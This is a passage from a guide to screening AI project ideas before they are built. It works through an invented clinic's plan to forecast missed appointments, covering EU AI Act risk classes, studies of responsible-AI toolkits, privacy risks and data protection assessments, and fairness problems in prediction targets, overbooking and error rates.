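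The team should start with the AI Act's bans, since a banned use ends the screening. Most of them, including the ban on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. A further ban, on apps that make fake nude images of people, took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

If no ban applies, the team checks whether the idea is a high-risk use. These uses include AI for hiring, credit scoring, and deciding who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. AI in some products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. Limited-risk uses mainly require openness, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. All other uses are minimal-risk.

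The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A team that screens an idea now should still classify it, because a system that takes a year to build may still be running when the duties begin. For example, public bodies and some private operators will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they deploy it.

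Under the EU AI Act, forecasting a clinic's missed appointments would probably be minimal-risk, whether the clinic phones the flagged patients or double-books them. A public clinic that used a year of flags to decide which patients to drop would come close to the Act's high-risk entry on eligibility for healthcare, and should ask a lawyer. The classification distinguishes the worst misuse on the clinic's card from the other uses, but it does not separate phoning from double-booking, the two actions the clinic is considering. "Minimal risk" means that the Act adds few duties, and data protection and equality law still apply.

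The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests assessing the benefits and harms of AI for individuals, groups, organisations and society. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an AI impact assessment.

### Whether the forms work

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) read 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies, to see whom the designers expected to do the work and how. They found that the toolkits mostly treat ethics as technical work for individual data scientists and engineers. Many call for teams to involve the people a system will affect, but few explain how. The toolkits also barely address power inside organisations. At the clinic, a receptionist might see that double-booking will fall hardest on patients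 who need an interpreter, while the manager who proposed the idea decides whether it goes ahead. Wong and colleagues did not watch teams use the toolkits, so their evidence shows gaps in the instructions but not whether those gaps caused projects to fail.

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications about 27 tools to see how people test them. They separate usability, or how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, or whether using it causes the intended change. Only four of the publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two of these tested workshop guides, one in a classroom and one in a series of pilot workshops. The third stated that its guide's social impact came from its effectiveness, and the fourth noted that usability measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

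Only two of the 27 tools were for problem formulation, the stage that matters most for screening. In many of the tests, one person used a tool alone, whereas in a company that person may need a manager's permission to spend time on it or act on the results. Berman and colleagues chose the tools for variety and finished their search in 2022, so the exact proportions may not hold for tools in general or for those available today.

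Later research is consistent with this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies that involved people working in industry, of which 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments. The review does report progress, however. Passi and Barocas found that teams often neglected fairness while formulating a problem, but studies from 2024 and 2025 describe many teams that check for biased data and unequal effects at that stage. Documentation has also become more routine, and for some employees it now counts towards performance targets.

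Deng and colleagues also report that practitioners worry documentation may turn into a compliance exercise, with little reflection. Performance targets could make that worse, since a manager can count completed forms more easily than good decisions. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, so it is more reliable about what people know and value than about what their products do.

Bogucka and colleagues' test of their template is typical of what researchers measure. They filled in the template for an AI meeting assistant, then showed eight AI practitioners and five compliance experts the resulting report and a baseline report with the usual structure of such documents. The participants found the new report more complete and broader in coverage. The study did not test whether either report would lead anyone to change the assistant.

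*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) studied a larger group, 90 people from law and AI engineering. It compared brainstorming methods, with and without AI help, by the quality of the ideas people produced, including how plausible and novel they were. Someone still has to act on those ideas. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that most approaches to evaluating AI systems still lack evidence of usability and effectiveness. They tested their own approach, in which outsiders assess a system, on two real systems and in interviews with six experts, and call the results early evidence.

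The positive results may also overstate how well the tools work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who volunteer to test responsible AI tools are more likely to already care about the subject. A form that works for them may do little for a manager who sees it as an obstacle.

None of these studies shows that teams using such a form drop or change more bad ideas than teams without one, which is a reason to start with something short. The clinic could use Vector's worksheet to decide whether it needs a model, add Microsoft's tables of harms and fairness for each of the two actions, and write its own questions about privacy and data. Canada's questionnaire would be worth the extra work if the clinic had many projects to compare, or if an outside body wanted a result in a standard form.

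The team could also collect its own evidence by noting, after each screening, what it changed because of an answer on the form. If nothing has changed after ten screenings, either the ideas were unusually good or the form isn't helping.

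## Privacy questions: what personal data the idea needs and what it could reveal

Vector's worksheet and Microsoft's template contain little about privacy, so a team that uses them has to add its own questions. These five are in working order:

1. Does the idea need personal data at all?
2. Which fields does it need, for what purpose, and did the organisation collect them for that purpose?
3. What could the system infer that people never disclosed?
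4. Who else could use the data or the output?
5. Could a simple rule or aggregate data do the job?

The last question depends on the answer to the first, because a team can judge a simpler version fairly only once it knows what the full version would expose.

### Whether the idea needs personal data

Personal data is any information about an identifiable person. The clinic needs it for one of its two proposals, phoning patients, because a receptionist has to know which patient to call. The other, double-booking, could use only totals. Patients miss 18% of appointments, so a session of 20 has between three and four gaps on average. The clinic could therefore accept a couple of extra bookings without making predictions about individual patients. Totals for each weekday, hour and length of wait would improve the estimate of missed appointments.

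Totals can still identify people when groups are small. Patients who need wheelchair transport have 600 appointments a year. If the clinic opens eight hours a day, five days a week, a table that splits these appointments by month, weekday and hour has 480 cells, with an average of 1.25 appointments in each. Anyone who knew when a neighbour had an appointment could look up whether the neighbour came. The clinic should merge cells that small before it shares the table.

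### Which fields, and why the clinic has them

For each field, the team should write down which step needs it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, has drafted a form that can help. EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) is meant for the long assessment that EU law sometimes requires, but a team can use one of its tables much earlier. The table has a row for each item of data, with columns for why the organisation needs it, who receives it, how long it is kept, and the justification for each answer.

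The template also has a table for secondary uses, where the organisation explains whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose. All seven fields on the clinic's card belong there. The clinic recorded each patient's language to book interpreters and each diagnosis to provide treatment. Patients probably don't expect either to affect whether they get a full appointment.

Organisations often reuse data this way because they already hold them. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023) identifies 39 incidents in which somebody used personal data for a new purpose without consent. In 22 of them, the organisation that had collected the data used them to build new AI features. The dating site OkCupid, for example, approached the AI company Clarifai about facial recognition, and Clarifai used photos from the site to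 build a service that estimated people's age, sex and race.

### What the system could infer

A model can produce sensitive information from fields that look harmless. In 2018, Argentina's government used a model that predicted teenage pregnancy in low-income areas from girls' names and addresses. The clinic's attendance records reveal more than names and addresses, because regular visits to an HIV or psychiatric department suggest a diagnosis even if the model isn't given diagnosis codes. Missed visits by a patient from a poor postcode might suggest money trouble.

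The flag is also an inference, and it marks the patient as unreliable. If the flag is wrong, the patient can't correct it without knowing it exists.

The clinic can look for such inferences on paper by taking the fields two at a time and noting what a curious colleague could conclude from each pair. Seven fields make 21 pairs, which a group can review in one meeting.

### The twelve privacy risks

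A list of known privacy risks helps a team find risks it would otherwise miss. Lee and colleagues built one from 321 incidents in a public repository of AI controversies that journalists maintain. They started from legal scholar Daniel Solove's 2006 classification of privacy harms and considered whether AI had created each risk, made it worse or left it unchanged. In 298 of the incidents (93%), AI had created the risk or made it worse.

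The table gives their twelve risks and the number of incidents that involved each one. An incident can involve several risks. The last column applies each risk to the clinic.

| Risk | Meaning | Incidents | How it could arise at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording what people do | 150 | Tracking patients' phones to see whether they are on their way |
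| Identification | Linking data to a particular person | 124 | Matching a supposedly anonymous file to named patients |
| Aggregation | Combining data to infer something they do not state | 49 | Inferring money trouble from postcode and missed visits |
| Phrenology and physiognomy | Inferring character, mood or preferences from physical features | 27 | Scoring how reliable a patient sounds on the phone |
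| Secondary use | Using data for a new purpose without consent | 39 | Using old flags to decide which patients to drop |
| Exclusion | Giving people no notice of, or control over, the use of their data | 149 | Never telling patients that the clinic forecasts their attendance |
| Insecurity | Protecting stored data carelessly | 17 | Emailing the training file to a supplier |
| Exposure | Revealing intimate matters that people normally conceal | 17 | Showing a diagnosis beside the flag on a front-desk screen |
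| Distortion | Spreading false or misleading information about people | 20 | Passing a wrong flag to another clinic as a fact |
| Disclosure | Revealing or sharing people's data improperly | 45 | Sending whole medical records to a supplier that needs dates |
| Increased accessibility | Making sensitive data easier for more people to reach | 23 | Opening every patient's attendance history to all staff |
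| Intrusion | Disturbing people's solitude in physical space | 160 | Calling a flagged patient at home again and again |

"Exclusion" here does not mean leaving people out of a dataset. Lee and colleagues warn that efforts to include more people can increase this risk if nobody asks for their consent.

The counts are a poor guide to what is likely at a clinic because they reflect what journalists reported, and cameras and face recognition make better news stories than a spreadsheet of appointments. Insecurity ranks near the bottom, but the clinic should still take it seriously. The list also omits harms in Solove's classification for which Lee and colleagues found no matching incident, such as interference with people's personal decisions. A patient might have that complaint if the clinic kept calling to persuade her to have a treatment she had already decided against.

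### Who else could use the data or the output

The clinic's card already lists a manager who might use a year of flags to drop patients. Sharing records with outsiders is also a privacy risk. Lee and colleagues describe how the UK's National Health Service shared the records of 1.6 million patients with Google, including mental health records and HIV diagnoses, to develop a model for detecting acute kidney injury. If the clinic chooses an outside supplier, it should send only the columns the forecast needs.

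The people who prepare the data can also expose it. The robot maker iRobot hired gig workers to label images from household robots, and some of them leaked private photos online. Public authorities may want data collected for another purpose. In Germany, police used data from Luca, a contact-tracing app for the Covid-19 pandemic, to find witnesses.

The clinic planned to protect patients by deleting each flag after the appointment, but then it couldn't measure the model's errors. It can fix this by updating four running totals for each group of patients before each deletion: flagged and came, flagged and missed, unflagged and came, unflagged and missed. The clinic then knows how often the model is wrong but has no history of any one patient's flags.

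Lee and colleagues conclude that technical protections such as federated learning and differential privacy address only some of the twelve risks. Federated learning trains a model without gathering everyone's records in one place, and differential privacy adds random noise so that a result barely depends on any one person's record. Neither would stop a manager from misusing an accurate flag on a named patient.

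### The least intrusive version

The simplest alternative to the model is still the fixed rule of telephoning everyone who missed their previous appointment. This rule uses one field that the clinic already has, needs no training data or supplier, and is easy to explain to patients. Each missed appointment leads to at most one such call, so the clinic would make no more than about 21,600 calls a year, or 83 on each of 260 working days. If the clinic can make that many calls, the model justifies the loss of privacy only if it finds clearly more of the patients who would miss their appointments with the same number of calls.

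If the clinic still wants the model, it should go through the card field by field. "Coarsen" in the table means keeping a less detailed version of the field. The last three rows add missing fields identified through the earlier questions about the target and the action.

| Field | What it is for | What it could reveal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past attendance | Forecast | Which departments a patient visits, and so their illnesses | Coarsen to the number of kept and missed appointments in the past two years |
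| Age | Forecast | Identity, when combined with other fields | Coarsen to ten-year bands |
| Sex | Forecast | Identity, when combined with other fields | Drop |
| Postcode | Forecast, as a sign of distance | Likely income and ethnicity | Coarsen to bands of travel time |
| Language | Forecast; choosing an interpreter | Likely national origin | Drop from the forecast; the caller sees it in the booking system |
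| Diagnosis codes | Forecast | Illnesses | Drop |
| Replies to text reminders | Target, which depends on whether the patient cancelled | Anything the patient wrote, such as a reason for not coming | Coarsen to "cancelled" or "did not cancel" |
| Days between booking and appointment | Forecast | Very little | Keep |
| Whether staff phoned before a past appointment | Correcting the training data | That staff were worried about the patient | Keep as "yes" or "no" |
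| Address and wheelchair use | Arranging transport | Home and disability | Keep for the caller only |

Some of these decisions may make the forecast less accurate. Certain illnesses make it harder to get to a clinic, so diagnosis codes might help, but nobody can know how much before testing. The clinic should therefore start without them. If analysts later want to add the codes, they should screen the idea again because the codes are a new source of data. By then, they can measure how much the simpler model misses. The clinic can also leave sex and language out of the forecast without deleting them, since it may need them to check whether the model is fair.

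### When EU law requires an impact assessment

For a clinic in the EU, a screening may be only the first step. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to result in a high risk to people, as EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) explains. Three cases always count:

- an extensive, systematic and automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
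- large-scale use of special categories of data, which include health data, or of criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area.

For other cases, the EDPB's template has nine criteria. The second column gives likely answers for the clinic.

| Criterion | The clinic's idea |
|---|---|
| Scoring or predicting things about people, such as their health, reliability or behaviour | Yes |
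| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Unlikely for phone calls; arguable if software double-books by itself |
| Systematic monitoring of people | Unlikely |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes, health data |
| Large scale | Probably, with 120,000 appointments a year |
| Matching or combining datasets | Yes, if the clinic joins booking data to medical records |
| Vulnerable people, who may find it hard to refuse | Yes, patients |
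| Innovative use of technology | Possibly |
| Processing that itself stops people from exercising a right or using a service or contract | No, unless the clinic uses flags to drop patients |

Under the regulators' 2017 guidelines, which the template cites, meeting two criteria is enough to require an assessment in most cases, and meeting one sometimes is. The clinic clearly meets three. It would need an assessment for telephoning as well as for double-booking, so the legal test gives no reason to prefer either proposal. The two assessments would differ, because the template has a section comparing the benefits with the effects on people's rights.

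Chambers' *EDPB adopts DPIA template*, a law firm's note, explains that the GDPR aims to have organisations evaluate the processing of personal data before they begin it. Processing covers collection, storage and use, so it includes copying old appointment records to train a model. The clinic should therefore finish the assessment before its analysts take the first extract, and a screening can make that a condition of going ahead.

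The clinic can use its answers to the earlier questions in much of the assessment. The template has a field for evidence that the plan is effective and the least intrusive option, including the alternatives considered. The clinic can enter its comparison with the phone-call rule there. It must also give a legal basis for using the data. For health data it needs a further reason from a list of ten, one of which covers managing health care services.

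These rules may soon change. The EDPB adopted the template in March 2026 and invited comments until 9 June. Once it is final, national authorities are to adopt it as their only form or align their own forms with it. Separately, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* describes one part of that proposal, a single EU list of the kinds of processing that do and do not require an assessment. National regulators currently have their own lists.

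The proposal is not yet law, unlike the Digital Omnibus amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and that talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own. The member states' position would also allow some use of sensitive data in developing and running AI systems, with added safeguards (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Even if that passes, the clinic would still have to decide whether it needs the diagnosis codes.

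### What US health privacy law adds

In the United States, the main law on health records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to health insurers, most clinics and hospitals, and companies that handle patient data for them. A clinic may generally use its records for its own operations without asking each patient, but it must use only the minimum needed for the purpose. The table of fields is a good way to show that it has done so. An outside supplier must sign a contract on protecting the data before it receives identifiable records.

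HIPAA does not cover properly de-identified data. One way to de-identify records is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including full postcodes and exact appointment dates. An appointment file that keeps exact dates therefore still falls under the law, even if it has no names.

HIPAA requires an analysis of security risks but has no direct equivalent of the EU's assessment. A US clinic could comply with HIPAA without considering whether patients would object to the forecast.

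### Why teams miss privacy risks

Lee and colleagues cite interviews with 35 AI practitioners, who had relatively low awareness of the privacy risks that AI creates or worsens, and little incentive or support to address them. Interviews can't show how often this harms a product, but they suggest that giving people a list of risks will solve only part of the problem.

Participants in the later Privy study, which tested the privacy worksheet from the section on describing the idea, had similar complaints. One expected a manager to reply that privacy was not the first priority. Another said developers who used the tool would not pass its report to senior managers, because it would show what the developers had missed. Someone outside the team that proposed the idea should therefore also receive the answers.

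### The Privy experiment

For the experiment, Lee and colleagues recruited 24 people who design or build consumer AI products, none of them privacy experts. Twelve used the worksheet as an ordinary document, with the list of twelve risks attached. The other twelve followed the same steps, but OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 suggested uses of the product, an example of each risk, and questions to prompt ideas for reducing that risk.

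Within each group, half the people assessed a meeting assistant that writes summaries from participants' video and audio. The other half assessed a social media feature that lets users choose an audience for a post by typing instructions such as "friends in music groups" and "no relatives". Each person had 25 minutes to describe the three most important risks and 15 minutes to plan how to reduce them.

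This produced 72 risks and 24 plans. Thirteen privacy experts each rated four reports on a six-point scale, without knowing which version had produced them. A 3 meant "slightly disagree" that the work was good in a given respect, and a 4 meant "slightly agree".

| What the experts rated | Worksheet alone | Worksheet with language model |
|---|---|---|
| Risks: relevant to the product | 4.06 | 5.09 |
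| Risks: severe if they happened | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| Plans: effective against the risks | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| Plans: a useful start for discussion | 3.42 | 4.69 |
| Plans: specific to the product | 3.46 | 4.96 |
| Plans: practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

The language model's version scored about a point higher on most measures, and all the differences were statistically significant. Both groups were better at finding risks than at dealing with them. With the worksheet alone, the average plan fell just below the middle of the scale on every measure.

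The participants didn't notice this gap. Across both groups, they considered their plans effective for 56 of the 72 risks. They rated the two versions about equally easy to use (76.0 and 75.6 out of 100) and equally useful. A team that chooses a tool by user ratings could easily choose the weaker one.

Lee and colleagues conclude that Privy helps people without privacy training produce good assessments. The experiment doesn't establish that for the worksheet, because nobody worked without a tool, and the people who used the worksheet might have found the same risks without it. The comparison shows only that adding a language model improved the reports.

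Even that improvement may have come about because the suggestions helped people think of more serious risks, or because the experts were rating text that the model had largely written, since participants could accept its examples unchanged. Several participants worried about relying on the model too much. The researchers chose the two consumer products and did not follow any product afterwards, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a clinic assessing its own idea.

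One participant deliberately thought of ideas before reading the model's suggestions, and clinic staff could do the same. They would fill in the worksheet themselves, then give a language model the concept card, which contains no patient records, and ask what they had missed. Because the plans were the weak part in both groups, the clinic should have its privacy officer review every proposed safeguard before anyone relies on it.

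## Fairness questions: who is affected, what is predicted and what follows from it

Protecting patients' data does not guarantee that the clinic will treat them fairly. The reduced forecast in the previous section uses neither language nor diagnosis codes, yet it could still lead the clinic to double-book patients who need an interpreter more often than others. A team can look for such problems before building a model by asking who the system affects, what kind of harm each group could suffer, whether the target measures what the team cares about, and what people will do with the prediction.

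### Who is affected

The clinic's card already lists the people affected. To screen for fairness, the team divides them into groups whose treatment it can compare. Some of these groups come from anti-discrimination law, such as those defined by race, sex, age or disability. Madaio notes in *AI Fairness Checklist* that the most important groups often depend on the setting. At the clinic, they include patients who need an interpreter or wheelchair transport, and perhaps people who can't answer the phone at work.

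People also belong to several groups at once, so a team that compares one group at a time can overlook those with the worst problems. Patients who need an interpreter account for 6% of the clinic's appointments, and patients who need wheelchair transport have 600 appointments a year. If 6% of those 600 also require an interpreter, 36 appointments a year involve both needs. That is too few to measure a model's errors, but the team can still work out how double-booking would affect one of these patients. She might wait so long that she misses her ride home, with nobody at the desk able to explain the delay in her language.

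### Kinds of harm

Madaio distinguishes five kinds of harm, and one system can cause several of them.

| Kind of harm | Meaning | How it could arise at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation | Some people get less than their fair share of opportunities, resources or information | Flagged patients get half a slot |
| Worse service | The system works less well for some people | The model wrongly flags interpreter patients more often |
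| Stereotyping | The system reinforces an existing stereotype | Receptionists see flags beside foreign names every day and start to expect those patients not to come |
| Denigration | The system is derogatory or offensive | The screen labels a patient "unreliable" |
| Over- or underrepresentation | The system gives a group too much or too little presence, or ignores it | The clinic tests the model only on patients who travel by themselves |

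Unfair allocation and worse service are the main risks for the clinic, and they need different remedies. Worse service often comes from errors, so a more accurate model may reduce it. Unfair allocation can happen even when every prediction is right, as with university financial aid.

The same event can also harm some groups more than others. A half-hour wait is a nuisance to a patient who drove to the clinic, but a patient who needs an interpreter may lose the whole appointment if the interpreter leaves for another booking.

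### Whether the target measures what the team cares about

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. No record measures health needs directly, so the algorithm used a proxy, the predicted cost of each patient's care in the coming year. It did not use race.

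The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients were sicker than White patients, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

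The algorithm predicted future costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The bias arose because the health system spends an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty getting transport or time off work, lower trust in health care, and discrimination. Whatever the reason, using cost to measure need made Black patients appear to need less care than equally ill White patients.

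Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
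| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding expensive patients and sick patients, but the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health and cost, and the measured bias fell by 84% with the rest of the method unchanged.

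Doctors had the medical records when they decided whether to enrol many of the patients, but they corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%. A team should therefore not rely on staff to make up for a bad prediction target.

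The 46.5% comes from a simulation. The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because records include only diagnosed illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count may understate how ill they are. But the researchers also found worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney results among Black patients with the same scores, so the gap does not depend on diagnoses alone.

A screening that asked whether equally sick people cost the same to treat could have caught this without any data from the algorithm. Researchers had known for at least two decades that they did not.

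For the clinic, the equivalent question is whether patients who do the same thing end up with the same record. The target is an appointment where the patient "neither came nor cancelled". If the clinic takes cancellations only by phone and in English, a patient who needs an interpreter may try to cancel and fail, and the clinic will record a missed appointment. Failed cancellations could then explain part of the difference between the 25% missed-appointment rate for patients who need an interpreter and the 18% rate overall.

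The target also suits double-booking better than offering transport. For double-booking, the clinic needs to predict empty slots, which the record captures well. For offering transport, it needs to know who would come if they had a lift, and the record does not distinguish those patients from people who forgot or got better. The clinic could learn more by asking some patients why they missed their appointments.

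### What happens when a clinic double-books

Scheduling researchers call the clinic's first proposal predictive overbooking, and developers still build tools for it. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* (2025), for example, describes a model that predicts missed appointments so that children's clinics can double-book. In *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2019), Samorani, Harris and colleagues studied the practice using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. They found that standard scheduling methods made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients.

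*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens with an example of five patients and four half-hour slots. The software chooses the schedule that minimizes a combination of patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime. It puts the two patients least likely to come in the same slot and the next least likely in the following slot. If both patients in the shared slot come, one waits half an hour, and the delay carries over to the next patient. Of the two patients most likely to come, one never waits and the other waits only if everybody comes. Since the forecast gives Black patients a higher risk of not coming, they get most of the bad slots, even if the forecast is accurate.

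The researchers compared four ways to reduce the gap. In the table, "loss of efficiency" means how much worse the schedule is than the standard one.

| Method | Extra waiting time for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | About 30% | None |
| Assume that every patient is equally likely to come | None | 14% |
| Leave postcode, marital status, employment and similar fields out of the forecast | 10% | 4% |
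| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | No significant difference | 1% |

Two of these methods resemble options from the privacy section. Removing fields reduced the gap but did not close it, because a patient's past attendance still reflected the same disadvantages. The clinic's reduced forecast also relies on past attendance, so it would probably have the same problem. Double-booking from totals, without individual forecasts, treats the groups equally but makes the schedule much less efficient.

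The most successful method requires the scheduling software to know each patient's race. The clinic's version would use each patient's language instead, a new use of sensitive data that raises a new privacy question. Shanklin and colleagues say that US rules limit the explicit use of such data in housing, lending and hiring but not in health care, and that the law varies by country, so the clinic would need a lawyer's advice. The figures come from simulations and one clinic's data, so the gap elsewhere could be larger or smaller.

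### What happens when a clinic phones

*Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial at MetroHealth, the American health system that used a forecast to choose whom to telephone. Everyone got the usual automated reminders, and some patients at high risk of missing their appointments also got a call. Schedulers offered transport or a remote appointment to people who said they couldn't travel. According to Case Western Reserve University, the calls improved attendance, especially among Black patients. TechTarget reports that Black patients who received calls had a 36% lower rate of missed appointments than those who did not. The forecast thus helped Black patients get care, although in another setting a forecast gave them longer waits.

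Phoning patients can reduce missed appointments across groups without narrowing the gap between them. *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments* (2019) compares missed appointments at a practice for adolescents and young adults before and after staff began phoning patients. The rate fell from 25.2% to 22.5% among patients who needed an interpreter and from 23.3% to 20.6% among those who did not. Both rates fell by 2.7 percentage points, so the gap stayed at 1.9 points. The study compared different years, so other changes may have contributed.

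The action a clinic takes on a prediction also determines whom the model's errors hurt. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, tested a model from the medical records company Epic on 92,457 patients in Texas. More than 142 health care organisations use the model. It was only slightly better than chance at predicting who would miss an appointment, and it underestimated missed appointments among Black patients by about 14%. A clinic that used these predictions to choose whom to call would therefore offer Black patients too little help, the risk the researchers raise. If the clinic instead double-booked the appointments it expected patients to miss, the same error would spare Black patients some of the waiting.

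### The clinic's errors in numbers

Suppose the clinic's model flags 60 of every 100 missed appointments in every group, a sensitivity of 60%. Its false positive rate is 25% for patients who need an interpreter and 12% for everyone else. These rates are invented, like the clinic's other figures.

| | Interpreter patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| All appointments | 7,200 | 112,800 |
| Missed | 1,800 | 19,800 |
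| Missed and flagged | 1,080 | 11,880 |
| Kept | 5,400 | 93,000 |
| Kept but wrongly flagged | 1,350 | 11,160 |

The sensitivity is realistic. In *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, Alananzeh, Khabaz and colleagues (2026) built models for a joint-replacement clinic in California. When the best model flagged the riskiest 20% of appointments, it caught about 60% of missed appointments and wrongly flagged about 18% of kept ones. Patients who needed an interpreter missed about 11% of their appointments, compared with about 7% for other patients. The published error rates cover all patients together, so they don't show whether the model was less accurate for those who needed an interpreter.

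In the invented clinic, most wrong flags are for patients who don't need an interpreter, because there are far more of them. But among patients who keep their appointments, those who need an interpreter are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Over a year, double-booking would put them in shared slots 1,350 times, usually with a longer wait, while telephoning would mean 1,350 unnecessary calls.

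Alananzeh and colleagues also recommend using these forecasts to offer support, such as transport or more personal reminders, rather than to restrict access to appointments.

### Choosing a fairness measure

A fairness measure is a number that a team compares between groups. The clinic's figures give four.

| Measure | What it is | Interpreter patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Share of all appointments that the model flags | 34% | 20% |
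| Sensitivity | Share of missed appointments that it flags | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | Share of kept appointments that it flags | 25% | 12% |
| Precision | Share of flags that turn out to be right | 44% | 52% |

Equal flag rates are called statistical parity. A related measure, calibration, applies when a model gives scores instead of a flag. A model is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of group. Obermeyer and colleagues write this as E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B], where Y is the outcome, R is the score, and W and B stand for White and Black patients. The cost algorithm passed this test when Y was cost and failed it when Y was health. A fairness measure can therefore mislead a team if it uses the same bad target as the model.

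The team should choose the measure that counts the people its action would harm. Double-booking harms patients who keep their appointments and have to share a slot, so the clinic should compare false positive rates. Telephoning fails patients who would miss an appointment but get no call, so the clinic should compare sensitivity. By these measures, the model is acceptable for calls but not for double-booking.

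A manager who favours double-booking might prefer precision, since 44% and 52% are fairly close, and argue that a flag means much the same thing in both groups. The team can't satisfy everyone by making all the measures equal, because the groups miss appointments at different rates. The measures are linked by this formula:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (missed ÷ kept) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

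The ratio of missed to kept appointments is 0.33 for interpreter patients (1,800 to 5,400) and 0.21 for others (19,800 to 93,000). If sensitivity and precision were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for interpreter patients, at 19% compared with 12% for others. If sensitivity were still equal but the false positive rate were 12% for both groups, precision would rise to 63% for interpreter patients and stay at 52% for others.

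The formula also shows that the difference in attendance explains only part of the clinic's problem. That difference alone would give interpreter patients a false positive rate of 19%, but their actual rate is 25%, so the model is also less accurate for them. Better data might reduce the part caused by lower accuracy, but the rest would remain as long as interpreter patients missed more appointments.

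Precision is a poor guide for double-booking because it doesn't show who is harmed by the errors. A patient who always attends can get a shared slot because similar patients often miss their appointments. The false positive rate measures how often patients who would attend are given shared slots.

The remedy also depends on what the clinic does with a flag. The clinic could require a higher risk score before it flags an interpreter patient, which would reduce both wrong flags and correct ones. If the clinic double-books flagged patients, interpreter patients would then wait less and the clinic would have a few more empty slots. If it telephones them instead, fewer interpreter patients would be offered a lift.

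The clinic needs to limit the rate of wrong flags itself as well as the gap between groups. It could close the gap by wrongly flagging 25% of other patients' kept appointments too, but that would raise their wrong flags from 11,160 to 23,250 and help nobody. A measure can also leave out what happens after a patient is flagged. If the person who calls speaks only English, the model's sensitivity for interpreter patients is still 60%, but few of them will get any help.

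At the concept stage, the team can already choose the measure and write down the largest gap it will accept, though nobody can measure these rates yet. If it waits for the results, it will be tempted to pick whichever measure the model passes.

### What the AI Fairness Checklist covers

The AI Fairness Checklist has six stages, and the first, "Envision", is for screening. Madaio suggests using it in meetings where a team imagines a product, thinks through how it could fail, or gets approval to start. The last stage, "Evolve", covers a system already in use.

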